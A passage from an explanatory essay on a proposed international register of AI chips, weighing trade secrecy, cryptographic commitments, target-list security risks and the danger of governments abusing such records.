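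Neither the EU nor China is known to have a public chip-by-chip register. A 2024 EU regulation requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their location, operator and energy use. A site with about 300 Ironwoods would meet that threshold, but its operator wouldn't have to list the chips. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for the most capable general-purpose models, which is a poor guide to how many chips a company owns. China's algorithm registry, which Shavit mentions, covers recommendation software, not hardware.

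### Trade secrets, target lists and political power

Hyperscalers have good commercial reasons to keep their chip counts private. Exact figures would help competitors estimate their costs and capacity, and help suppliers negotiate prices. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets. A register could adopt a similar rule and publish only national totals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly suggests that the US and its allies share limited, aggregated information about data centres.

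These protections work better against competitors than against rival governments. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body would share information about declared training runs with the US and China so that both could check it. *Article IV* of a companion draft would keep such information confidential unless the agency found a violation. That protects companies better, but governments would have to trust the agency.

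Cryptography could reduce the conflict. Shavit proposes that companies give inspectors a digital fingerprint of their training records and reveal the contents only in a secure setting. A chip owner could similarly submit a fingerprint of each entry in its chip list and reveal only the entries that inspectors select. The owner could not then change an entry unnoticed. Inspectors would still need factory records to know whether the owner had left chips off the list.

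A list of sites also creates a security risk, because an enemy or saboteur could use it to choose targets. Supporters can reply that satellites already show the largest data centres. The 1991 START I arms treaty also included a classified agreement under which the US and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their declared strategic weapons. But a chip register would add smaller sites and the computing power at each. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that governments could more easily disable chips concentrated in known places, which is unlikely to reassure a country worried about attack. Secrecy rules therefore answer only part of this objection.

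Finally, a register could give governments too much power over a technology that many people depend on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials could abuse it, and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligent AI. That argument would persuade only readers who think that superintelligence is likely and that the agreement would prevent it.

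In Buterin's design, the weekly signatures apply to every device, so no government could use them to shut down a rival's chips while exempting its own military. A register has no such built-in protection, and its records could help a government target one company or country as easily as they could support an equal limit on everyone. Sastry and colleagues would reduce the effect on individuals by tracking only chips, or quantities of chips, that raise few privacy concerns. In-house accelerators fit that description well because nearly all of them belong to large companies.
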